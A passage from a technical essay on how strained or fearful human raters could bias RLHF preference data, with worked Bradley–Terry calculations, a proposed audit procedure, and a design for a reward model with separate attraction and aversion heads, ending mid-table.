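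A large replication supports only half of the finding about fear. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans online. People who were more fearful in general were less optimistic about future events (a correlation of −.39). But fearfulness had almost no correlation (−.03) with willingness to gamble in a problem about a pandemic. Both results for fear held when Lu and colleagues controlled for anger and happiness. Anger, unlike fearfulness, predicted riskier choices.

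The replication did not include the study in which experimenters provoked the emotions, so its results are about people who are often afraid. They are weaker evidence about a normally calm rater at the end of a bad shift.

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants. On average, fear correlated .22 with caution, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. The simple averages were similar for risky choices (.19) and estimates of risk (.17). They were also similar for fear that experimenters induced (.15) and ordinary differences in fearfulness (.16). Results varied widely between studies, and Wake and colleagues could explain only some of that variation.

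Stress can evidently carry over from one task to the next. The closest parallel to a strained rater is an experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, in which participants did a stressful task unrelated to the risk they later judged. The task raised their blood pressure and made the risky situation feel more stressful, and they judged the risk to be higher.

These studies concern gambles or dangerous events, not ratings of chatbot responses. They make it plausible that fear a rater brings to the task raises aversion scores, or the weight w that the rater gives to aversion, but they don't show by how much. They also give a reason to doubt that strain always has this effect, since long hours and low pay may well make people angry instead of afraid, and an angry rater might be less cautious than usual.

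### How strain could reach a reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what would happen if strain did affect raters' choices. They add the rater's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

Here r(A | s) is the score that response A has for a person in state s. A dataset mixes labels from many states, so a reward model learns from the average of these probabilities. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a changed state, and the change moves the probability of choosing A from p₀ to p₀ + δ, the average is

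(1 − f) p₀ + f (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f δ.

Suppose strain raises w, the weight on aversion in the running example, from 0.7 to 1.3. The chance of choosing the frank report over the deferral then falls from 89% to 11%. The last column shows the report's score minus the deferral's in a scalar reward model that fits the average exactly.

| Labels from strained raters | Frank report preferred | Fitted lead of the report |
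| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 34% | −0.65 |

With 30% of labels from strained raters, the calculation is 0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 11% = 66%. The two responses are the same in every row, but the reward model scores the report higher in the second row and the deferral higher in the fourth.

Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters doesn't help, because the figure would only settle more firmly at 66%. Averaging cancels errors that are equally likely to go either way, but strain in this example always pushes people away from the report, even if the strained raters work independently.

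Shared working conditions add a second problem. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same disturbing material may have good and bad days together, so their labels contain less independent information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure this with a standard formula from survey research. When raters come in clusters of n people whose labels have a correlation of ρ, the developer should divide the number of raters by

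1 + (n − 1) ρ.

For clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who give one label each provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The standard error of the 66% figure grows from 1.5 percentage points to 6.9. The correlation adds uncertainty to a figure that the strain had already shifted. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

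Training the policy can magnify a small shift in preference. If strain moves a preference from 50% to 53%, the fitted difference between the two responses' scores changes by only 0.12. But at the optimum of the RLHF objective, changing that difference by Δr multiplies the odds of one response against the other by e^(Δr/τ), where τ is the objective's penalty weight. With τ = 0.1, a change of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

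A developer has to diagnose the distortion by comparing groups of labels, because no single label can be confidently classed as distorted, even with every number in the example known. In the mix with 30% strained raters, strained raters make 78% of the choices in favour of the deferral, and rested raters who happened to prefer it make the other 22%. The developer therefore can't repair the damage by finding and deleting the strained labels, and deleting every choice in favour of the deferral would make the report look unanimously popular.

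### Five predictions and an audit

The increase in w is an assumption of the running example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strain to have a different effect, which is to make raters favour comforting answers. They predict a taste for replies that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions and wait a long time before offering advice. Their name for this style is "survival level emotional authenticity". They make five predictions:

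1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. The style is strongest in a model's answers about trauma, loneliness and loss, and weakest in its answers to neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are distressed, affected models do more validating for each attempt to redirect the user toward advice or help.
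5. When a prompt is on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires data that companies keep private. The other four are about the finished model, which could be comforting because its developer wanted it to be. The fifth also conflicts with the simplest account of frightened raters, in which fear makes them favour refusals.

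The predictions also don't clearly separate fear-driven from desire-driven feedback. A distressed rater who longs for a kind answer is drawn to it, which raises the attraction score even though the longing began with distress. A developer who looked only for inflated aversion scores would miss this effect of distress.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral matters and borderline safety questions. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and software then measures the style of the answers. One measure is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect the user. An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3.

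A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o provided preference ratings for that model's training, so any effect of human strain would have had to pass through GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot tests whether the measures work and can't show that strained raters caused a difference.

Developers with access to their own raters' records can check more directly by looking for preferences that drift during a session, or after a run of disturbing prompts, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, the hypothesis becomes less likely. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels can't replace this check, because labels from the same strained raters contain the same shift.

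The framework is still a hypothesis, and there is no direct evidence that strain has shifted any RLHF preference data. Most documented cases of strain are among people who do content moderation or safety labelling. Some of them may also compare chatbot responses, but public reports rarely give the number.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found direct evidence that raters' answers are unstable. They examined the PRISM feedback data and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When one person had scored the same or very similar material twice, they counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

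By this standard, 36% of 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main figure is 20% of 683 pairs, but a check on a much larger pool gives about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs of inconsistent ratings in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and answered only because the task required it. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever was most noticeable. For instance, an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and cowardly the next. These causes are the researchers' interpretations. They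 also selected pairs with large gaps between scores, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

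Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. But according to the paper's appendix, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half moves the overall mean by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

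The appendix also reports flips for each half separately, using repeated samples of five raters. Compared with samples from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts are evidently so close that almost any change of raters would flip them.

More consistent raters also tended to be harsher, with a correlation of −.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Neither dataset analysis measured fear, so this result doesn't show that fear makes people both strict and consistent, or that calm people are careless. The measure of inconsistency used here is also indirect, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who gives mild self-harm prompts 10 and severe ones 90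 may look inconsistent even if they judge every prompt carefully.

The running example shows why even a perfect measure of consistency would not detect fear. A rested rater who prefers the frank report 89% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%. A strained rater who prefers it 11% of the time has the same probability of matching answers, so the two look equally reliable. But if a rater is rested on the first occasion and strained on the second, that probability falls to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. As with fatigue, repeating an item reveals strain only if the rater's circumstances change in between.

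### A procedure for testing the cause

The rating form for attraction and aversion already repeats one pair in ten and has some raters choose which response they would reject. A few additions would let researchers test whether raters' circumstances are changing their answers.

1. Choose about 20 pairs of responses. Most should involve a conflict, like the frank report and the deferral. A few should be control pairs with no difference in aversion, such as a clear soup recipe with an attraction of 7 and a vague one with an attraction of 1.
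2. Show every pair to each rater twice, on different days if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, and estimate that repeating 5% of items adds 5% to the cost of labelling.
3. Change the workload between the two occasions. Compare a normal session with a shorter one that has breaks and no disturbing material, and randomise which comes first.
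4. Vary the penalties for mistakes separately, for example by paying a flat rate on some days. If workload and penalties change together, the results can't show which one mattered.
5. Reverse the framing in some pairs. One version of the scan report might say that eight in ten growths like this are harmless, and the other that two in ten are cancerous.
6. Compare the changes in the attraction and aversion scores with the changes in the choices.

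Lightening raters' normal workload is better than increasing it, because deliberately exposing them to distressing material could harm them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that experiments that induce stress would need ethical review.

The last step separates two ways in which fear can work. It might make the report seem more frightening, which is a change in perception. Or it might leave the report exactly as frightening as before but make the rater less willing to put up with it, which is a change in the weight w. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that

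w = [difference in attraction − ln(p / (1 − p))] / difference in aversion.

The table applies this to the report and the deferral, using invented results. Throughout, the report's attraction is 7 higher than the deferral's, and the deferral's aversion is zero.

| Session | Aversion to the report | Report chosen | Implied weight (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rested | 7 | 89% | 0.7 |
| Strained, perception changed | 10 | 50% | 0.7 |
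| Strained, weight changed | 7 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Strained, both changed | 9 | 20% | 0.93 |

The second and third rows have the same choices and differ only in their ratings. A changed aversion rating suggests that the rater perceives the response differently, while a changed choice with stable ratings suggests that the rater weighs desire and aversion differently. Neither inference is certain, because a rater might remember the earlier score and repeat it, or start using the top of the scale more freely when tired.

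A rater who clicks at random also chooses the report half the time, which gives the same result as the third row. The control pairs are included to tell the two cases apart. The clear soup recipe leads by 6 in attraction and the recipes don't differ in aversion, so a rater should pick it almost every time, whatever w is. If choices between the recipes also fall toward 50%, the rater has stopped paying attention.

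The framing test has mixed support. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw fearful or angry faces before choosing between a sure option and a gamble. Fearful faces made them more cautious when the options were framed as gains, which widened the gap between gain and loss framings. Angry faces removed the gap. If the same happens with chatbot responses, the two versions of the scan report should produce a bigger difference in strained sessions than in rested ones. But Lu and colleagues found no link between general fearfulness and the size of the framing effect, so a developer shouldn't rely on this test alone.

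These comparisons need a lot of data unless the effect is large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 4,350 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53%. Repeating items within raters lowers that number, and correlations among raters who work together raise it. A small pilot that finds no difference has probably ruled out only shifts as large as those in the running example.

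### Other reasons for cautious judgements

Written guidelines can make relaxed raters look fearful. Suppose new instructions say that a chatbot should leave every prognosis to a doctor. Raters would start choosing the deferral over the frank report while their attraction and aversion scores stayed the same, which is the pattern in the third row of the table. A change in guidelines also affects all raters at once, much as a shared bad week would, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list it among the factors an audit must control for. The effect of strain should fade after a rest, but the effect of a guideline should not.

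Expertise is harder to separate from fear because it changes what people perceive. A cancer nurse may give the report a high aversion score after seeing patients misread similar ones and cancel their appointments. The nurse fears a real harm and knows something other raters don't, so removing the most cautious raters from a dataset risks removing the most knowledgeable ones. The developer should keep the nurse's score if it stays high after the nurse has rested and when there are no penalties, and if other nurses independently agree.

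Some people are also more cautious than others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant. Nate tries to get a table there, and Kate books the mediocre one. They differ only in their attitude to risk.

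Kate may not be afraid of anything. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so caution alone isn't a sign of distortion. The procedure handles this case well because it compares each rater's judgements on different days. If Kate's weight on aversion is 1.3 in both sessions, that is a stable preference the reward model should learn from.

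Penalties can distort a label without frightening anyone. Suppose a rater loses $5 for approving a response that an auditor later calls harmful, and nothing for rejecting a good one. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor will object to the scan report, approving it costs 50 cents on average and rejecting it is free. Both a calm rater who wants to be paid and an anxious one will reject the report. Step 4 would show that the penalty had changed the label, but it would not show what the rater felt. Either way, the remedy is to change the penalty.

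## Fitting a reward model with two outputs and checking what they measure

Good working conditions give a developer cleaner ratings and choices, but only for responses that people have read. A reward model has to predict attraction and aversion for the rest. The design proposed here combines parts of existing reward models, but the combination is untested.

### One body with two heads

The two-output model keeps the language-model body of a scalar reward model and adds a second head. If h is the body's summary of a prompt and response, the two scores are

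a = softplus(p · h + b)

v = softplus(q · h + c),

where p and q are lists of weights, one for each number in h, and b and c are constants. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) keeps both scores above zero. It turns 8 into 8.0003 and −5 into 0.007, so it hardly affects high scores and squeezes negative values toward "none". If h contains 4,096 numbers, the second head adds 4,097 parameters to a model that already has billions.

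The ratings and the choices need different losses. For a rating, the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the rater's. For a choice, it comes from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to net values:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k(u_A − u_B)), where u = a − w v.

The new quantity k, the sharpness, converts points on the rating scale into the units of the formula. The running example has used k = 1. Writing a* and v* for the rater's scores, the total loss is

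(a − a*)² + (v − v*)² − λ log P(the rater's actual choice),

with the squared terms added up over both responses and λ setting how much choices count. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same two kinds of loss, squared error for ratings and the logarithmic loss for comparisons, to fit single rewards.

Suppose early in training the model gives the frank scan report an attraction of 6 and an aversion of 4, and already scores the polite deferral correctly at 1 and 0. The rater scored the report 8 and 7, then chose the deferral. With w, k and λ all equal to 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 27%. The choice loss therefore pushes the report's attraction down and its aversion up, each with a slope of 0.73. The ratings push both scores up, with slopes of 4 and 6. Attraction therefore rises overall, whereas the choice loss alone would have lowered it. The rise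 is correct because the rater rejected the report for being frightening, not for being dull.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that regression on several attribute ratings is less common than Bradley–Terry training, but that models trained this way have repeatedly topped RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The model in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) has one head for overall preference and several for specific attributes, all on a shared body. The paper's theory assumes that the attribute scores together rise with overall preference, so an aversion score would have to be negated.

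*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares three designs for reward models that handle images as well as text. The first has a single head, and the second has parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third, a sequential design, trains those two heads, freezes them and then trains a small network to combine their scores. The policy trained with the sequential design improved only marginally, while the one trained with the single head ended up far worse than before training. Developers routinely train policies on scalar reward models, so this collapse is weak evidence against them in general and more likely reflects something about this task or this run.

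### What each kind of data determines

| Data | What it determines |
| --- | --- |
| Attraction ratings | a, including its zero |
| Aversion ratings | v, including its zero |
| Choices between responses with equal aversion | the sharpness k |
| Choices between responses that differ in aversion | the trade-off weight w, once k is known |
| "I would use neither" | the net value a response needs before a rater would use it |

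The clear soup recipe (attraction 7) and the vague one (attraction 1) both score 0 on aversion, so the choice between them depends on k but not on w. If 95% of raters pick the clear recipe, k is ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 6, or 0.49. Suppose 30% of the same raters choose the scan report over the deferral. The report scores 7 higher than the deferral on both attraction and aversion, so 0.49 × (7 − 7w) = ln(0.3 / 0.7), which gives w = 1.25. Assuming k = 1 would have given w = 1.12.

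If a reward model is trained only on comparisons, the split between attraction and aversion is arbitrary, even when both scores look plausible. An engineer can reveal this by retraining the model from a different random starting point. If the predicted choices stay the same but the attraction and aversion scores change, the labels on the two outputs are meaningless.

Most comparisons will come without ratings. For those pairs, the engineer can leave out the squared terms and still train the model on the choice. The ratings then have to cover every kind of prompt on which the developer plans to use the separate scores, because the split between the scores will be a guess on any kind of prompt without ratings.

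A shared body can also learn spurious correlations from the ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes reward models with one head per objective, where the type of prompt correlates with the objective that raters judged. The body may then treat the prompt type as a cause of the reward. This could easily happen here if, to guard against halo effects, one group of raters scores only attraction and another only aversion. If the aversion group mostly gets medical questions, the aversion head could learn to react to anything medical.

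The paper's remedy is to add an adversary, a small network that learns to predict the objective from the body's summary, and to train the body to make those predictions fail. A developer who controls the data collection can more simply assign prompts to the two groups at random.

Noisy ratings create a different problem. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less accurately they predicted which response people preferred, with a correlation of −.96 on one dataset. Li and colleagues also prove that a rule whose ratings don't favour the preferred response gets almost no weight when the weights are fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. Careless aversion ratings could similarly make w look small, and a developer might conclude that raters don't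 mind being frightened. Estimating w from the heads' predictions instead of from raw ratings should help, because random errors tend to cancel when a head learns from many responses.

ENCORE gives a head less weight the more evenly its ratings are spread, which would be a bad rule for aversion. Most responses repel nobody, so most aversion ratings will be zero. A head that rated every response zero would get the largest possible weight under ENCORE's formula.

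### A mean and a variance

Some reward models that look almost the same have outputs with a quite different meaning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also attach two linear heads to a shared body. One predicts the average value of a response and the other predicts the variance around that average. The chance that someone prefers A to B is

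Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. A large variance pulls the prediction toward 50%, so the model can represent disagreement between raters without moving the two averages together.

Disagreement and uncertainty are not ambivalence. In each row below, the average net value is 1.

| Raters | Net values | Standard deviation |
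| --- | --- | --- |
| All torn in the same way (attraction 8, aversion 7) | all 1 | 0 |
| All cold (attraction 1, aversion 0) | all 1 | 0 |
| Half drawn (5, 0) and half repelled (0, 3) | 5 and −3 | 4 |
| All torn (8, 7), with weights of 0.7 and 1.3 | 3.1 and −1.1 | 2.1 |

A perfect mean-and-variance model predicts the same mean and variance for the torn raters and the cold raters in the top two rows. It predicts the highest variance for the two camps, even though no rater in them is ambivalent.

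In the last row, raters agree about a response and differ only in how they weigh aversion, so the standard deviation of its net value is the aversion score times the standard deviation of the weights, here 7 × 0.3. In this special case, a variance head would measure aversion up to a constant. But a developer who had only the variance couldn't tell this case from one with two groups of raters who have different tastes.

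### What an anchor contributes to a zero point

Comparisons don't uniquely determine the mean and variance either. Adding a constant to every mean changes no predicted choice, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number. Fang and colleagues set the offset and scale with anchors, labels that show whether a single response is above each of two thresholds.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of being above the lower one and a 50% chance of being above the upper one. In a normal distribution, 84% of cases lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean, and 50% lie above the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two different thresholds are always enough to determine both values. They train the model on the comparison loss plus a weighted anchor loss.

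The tests used four datasets in which raters often disagreed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the dataset MultiPref, scored 71.7% on RewardBench with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 73.2% with a variance head. Adding anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the latter score to 80.4%. On the PPE-P benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%, but anchors improved PPE-P scores after training on some of the other datasets. Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between the mean and the standard deviation.

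The gains on RewardBench may have little to do with variance. The anchor labels came from strong outside models, and none of the baselines were trained on them. A scalar model might have improved just as much with the same labels.

The source of the labels also limits what zero means. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the outside model's scores, after subtracting the average. If the upper threshold is the 70th percentile, 30% of responses will be above it even if every response in the dataset is dreadful. Zero is therefore the average of the outside model's scores for the training responses. It would have a more useful meaning if the labels came from a human judgement such as "I would use this".

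An anchor can also be a learned quantity. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, work with methods like direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rely on an implicit reward. Their method, UAPO, learns an anchor score t for each prompt and uses the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − t) − log σ(t − r(rejected)).

Each term involves only one response, so the method can also learn from unpaired responses. For fixed scores, the loss is lowest when the anchor t is halfway between the scores of the two responses. If the preferred response scores −3 and the rejected one −6, the anchor is −4.5, which puts the preferred response 1.5 points above it even though that response is bad.

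In an example from the paper, anchors vary widely between prompts. The anchor was −10.8 for a request to remove non-prime numbers from a list and −19.9 for a request to explain all machine-learning algorithms. The preferred response to the second request scored −11.3, which is below the first prompt's anchor. An anchor separates winning from losing responses to one prompt, so it doesn't show whether a response is good or bad.

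UAPO's results are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a baseline, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.8% to 70.2% for Gemma-2-9B and left it at 41.2% for Llama-3-8B. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same Llama model scored 32.1% with UAPO and 33.9% with DPO. When Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 40% of the training data, the anchored version of another method, SimPO, lost 2.1% of its length-adjusted win rate on Mistral-7B, while plain SimPO lost 9.0%. On Llama, however, the anchored version's unadjusted win rate fell by 12.2% and plain SimPO's by 2.9%.

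The results on ties are more relevant to a second score. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally valid answers. On these questions, UAPO scored 36.1 with Gemma, compared with 20.7 for DPO. With Llama, the scores were nearly the same, at 19.4 for UAPO and 19.6 for DPO.

The proposed two-output model takes its zeros from the rating form: "not at all" sets the zero of each scale, and the "neither" button sets the zero of the net value. Safe RLHF's cost model similarly takes its zero from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. The two-output model's zeros depend on raters using the bottom of the scale consistently, which they may not do.

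### Tests against a scalar model

The simplest test is to compare how well the two-output model and a scalar model with the same body predict held-out choices. The scalar model must also be trained on the ratings, for example by learning to predict each rater's a* − w v*. Otherwise, any advantage of the two-output model could come entirely from its extra data, as may have happened with the anchored variance model.

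In a fair comparison, the one-output and two-output models might well perform equally, since one score is enough when all raters weigh aversion the same way. The two-output model should do better when the test includes raters with different weights and the engineer estimates each rater's w from their other choices. Detecting a small difference requires a large test set, because with 2,000 held-out choices, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

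Ties and refusals need separate analyses because a scalar model can learn to predict ties but may miss refusals that depend on aversion alone. The engineer can fit two small models to predict refusals, one from the net values and the other from both scores. If the model using both scores does no better on new data, the second score isn't helping to predict refusals.

The correlation between the outputs is another check. At −.95, the attraction score accounts for about 90% (0.95²) of the variance in the aversion score. The remaining variance might still matter for a few responses like the scan report, but for most purposes the model has one output.

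The model's two outputs can correctly correlate more strongly than the ratings do, because random errors weaken the correlation between ratings and a good model averages many of those errors out. If ratings correlate at −.48 and each scale has a reliability of 54%, the underlying reactions correlate at −.48 / .54, or −.89, so outputs that correlate at −.89 would be right. The engineer should also calculate the correlation within each kind of prompt, since mixing prompts about recipes and prognoses can hide a strong correlation or create one.

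The engineer still needs to test whether the aversion head measures aversion, and can do so by editing responses in ways that should change only one reaction. The scores below are invented.

| Edit | Attraction | Aversion | Sign of a faulty head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank report, reworded more gently | 8 → 8 | 7 → 3 | Attraction falls as well |
| Deferral, with a useful explanation of how doctors read scans | 1 → 5 | 0 → 0 | Aversion rises because the answer now mentions illness |
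| Clear recipe, padded with filler | 7 → 5 | 0 → 2 | Attraction rises with length |
| Frank report, changed to say the growth is not malignant | 8 → 8 | 7 → 1 | Aversion stays high because the word "malignant" is still there |

Raters have to score the edited versions too, because an edit meant to change one reaction may change both. For example, gentler wording could also be vaguer, which should lower attraction.

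### Whether an output measures what its name says

ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, has 19 labelled outputs and a small network that weights them based on the prompt. An informal audit in 2026 tested whether the outputs matched their labels. To pass, an output had to rank the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, only one output passed, and the helpfulness output ranked the preferred response higher in 43% of pairs. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 outputs passed.

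The audit then used the attribute ratings in HelpSteer2 to find pairs that differed clearly on one attribute and little on the others. The verbosity output's accuracy rose from 39% on HH-RLHF to 95% on pairs that differed in verbosity. The complexity output's accuracy rose from 38% to 86%, though on only 35 pairs. These outputs track their labels, but a test on general preferences couldn't show this because an accurate verbosity score looks wrong when the rater prefers the shorter answer.

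The failure on HH-RLHF may have an even simpler explanation. The audit treated the first 800 pairs of the dataset as a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, but the harmlessness pairs may come first in the file. The dataset's opening examples, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* reproduces, concern crude pranks and heavy drinking. If the harmlessness pairs do come first, a helpfulness output should often rank the rejected response higher, because the more helpful answer to a request for a nasty prank is often the more harmful one.

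It is still worrying that the outputs evidently respond to much the same thing. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness output was right 67% of the time, and four outputs with other labels were right 71% or 72% of the time, though the gap could be chance. The heads' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so most of the overlap probably comes from the body. If two features in the body's summary correlate at .9, a head that reads only the first and a head that reads only the second will have outputs that also correlate at .9.

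The equivalent test for the aversion head uses pairs that raters scored at least four points apart on aversion and at most one point apart on attraction. The aversion head should rank these pairs correctly, and the attraction head's accuracy should be close to 50%. The reverse should hold for pairs that differ only in attraction.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* tries another way to make a reward model understandable. It gives the model four measured features along with the text: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it is a refusal. On HH-RLHF, the best of ten models improved from 0.74 to 0.84 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen preferred response scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Adding only toxicity raised it to 0.80, only similarity to 0.79, only length to 0.77, and only refusal to 0.76. The gain from length is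 surprising because preferred responses are only about 16 characters longer on average and the model already had the text.

Toxicity is a poor measure of aversion, because the frank scan report would score near zero on it and still frighten the patient. The model also combines all four features into a single output, which the study then divides among the words of a response. In two answers to a person who feels better when drunk, the word "alcohol" raised the score by 0.72 where the answer went on to suggest breathing exercises, but by only 0.14 where it began by approving of the drinking. These figures help explain why the model gave a score, but they don't show why the rater made the choice. The rater may have been alarmed by the approving answer or found the breathing exercises helpful.

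### Valence inside language models

Two heads would be easier to fit if the body of the language model already represented good and bad things separately. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports this kind of separation in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each test used three versions of a prompt. In one set, the writer got into a dream PhD programme, was rejected by it, or had received an email about it.

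The method, activation patching, runs a model on the good-news or bad-news version and saves its internal activity at one layer. It then runs the model on the neutral version with that activity swapped in, and measures how far the next-word prediction shifts toward words like "congratulations" and away from words like "sorry". Across 100 prompts of each kind, the effect of good news typically peaked 53–66% of the way through the layers, and that of bad news 14–27%. Venkatesh suggests a likeness to the human bias toward negative information, but also offers the simpler explanation that words like "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise without much context. An aversion head that relied on such early signals would probably fail the "not malignant" test.

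Venkatesh may have chosen the wrong layer for bad news. The paper defines the effect of a patch as the change in the score and picks the layer where that change is highest. Bad news lowers the score, so unless the code ignored the sign, it would have picked the layer where bad news mattered least. The steering experiments, which add a direction to the model's activity, add to this concern. Adding the good-news direction moved at least 92% of neutral prompts toward positive words in every model, and subtracting it moved 70–84% toward negative ones. The direction from the bad-news layer had a weak effect in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third.

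A single axis would also produce a good-news direction that works both ways. Another test required good and bad news about the same topic to push the score in opposite directions, and 69%, 80% and 85% of prompts passed in the three models. Venkatesh takes this as strong evidence that the models track valence and not just the topic. But if each model's accuracy on good news were independent of its accuracy on bad news, we would expect pass rates of 70%, 79% and 85%, so the test adds almost nothing to the accuracy figures. Every prompt contained only good news or only bad news, so the experiment couldn't have detected ambivalence.

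*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three larger claims about functional valence, meaning internal states that function like pleasant and unpleasant feelings whether or not the system is conscious of them. In one of the studies, by Han and colleagues, a small language model learned to move through a maze described in text, with one emoji marking rewards and another marking penalties. The model's internal directions for reward and penalty were nearly opposite, which suggests a single axis. But as in Venkatesh's prompts, no square in the maze was both good and bad.

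Another of the studies, by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension of variation among them correlated at .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The model used the same directions for its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. An aversion head could therefore pick up the emotion in a text instead of the reader's reaction to it, and score a sad poem as repellent to a user who had asked for one.

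Williams concludes that the evidence doesn't establish functional valence. The internal states are real and affect what the models write, but they could equally be something like preferences, beliefs about emotions, or part of playing a character. Few of the experiments tested whether the states make a model seek more or less of something, and none tested whether a model acts to change the state itself. Williams also leaves open whether the human brain represents valence on one dimension or two.

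Both papers study language models' own processing, and neither tests how a reward model represents human motives. An engineer with paired ratings could test this using only the body, by freezing the language model, fitting a linear predictor of each rating at every layer, and testing the predictors on new responses. If the aversion predictor still predicts raters' aversion to responses like the scan report after the engineer removes everything the attraction score explains, the body contains the information a second head needs.

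## Combining the two scores into one training objective

The policy has to produce one response, however well the two heads predict attraction (a) and aversion (v). The obvious way to use both scores is to train on their net value, u = a − w v, where w is a weight fixed by the developer. A scalar reward model that had learned the same u would train exactly the same policy, so once w is fixed, the second head adds nothing to training.

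The objection holds for fixed weighted sums, but some other rules partly avoid it. The table shows how three rules score the scan report, its gentler version, its graphic version and the polite deferral. A higher number means training favours the response more.

| Response | Attraction, aversion | Weighted sum, w = 1 | Limit on each response | Log-sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank report | 8, 7 | 1 | −22 | −4.0 |
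| Gentler report | 8, 3 | 5 | 8 | −0.7 |
| Polite deferral | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| Graphic account | 20, 9 | 11 | −30 | −6.0 |

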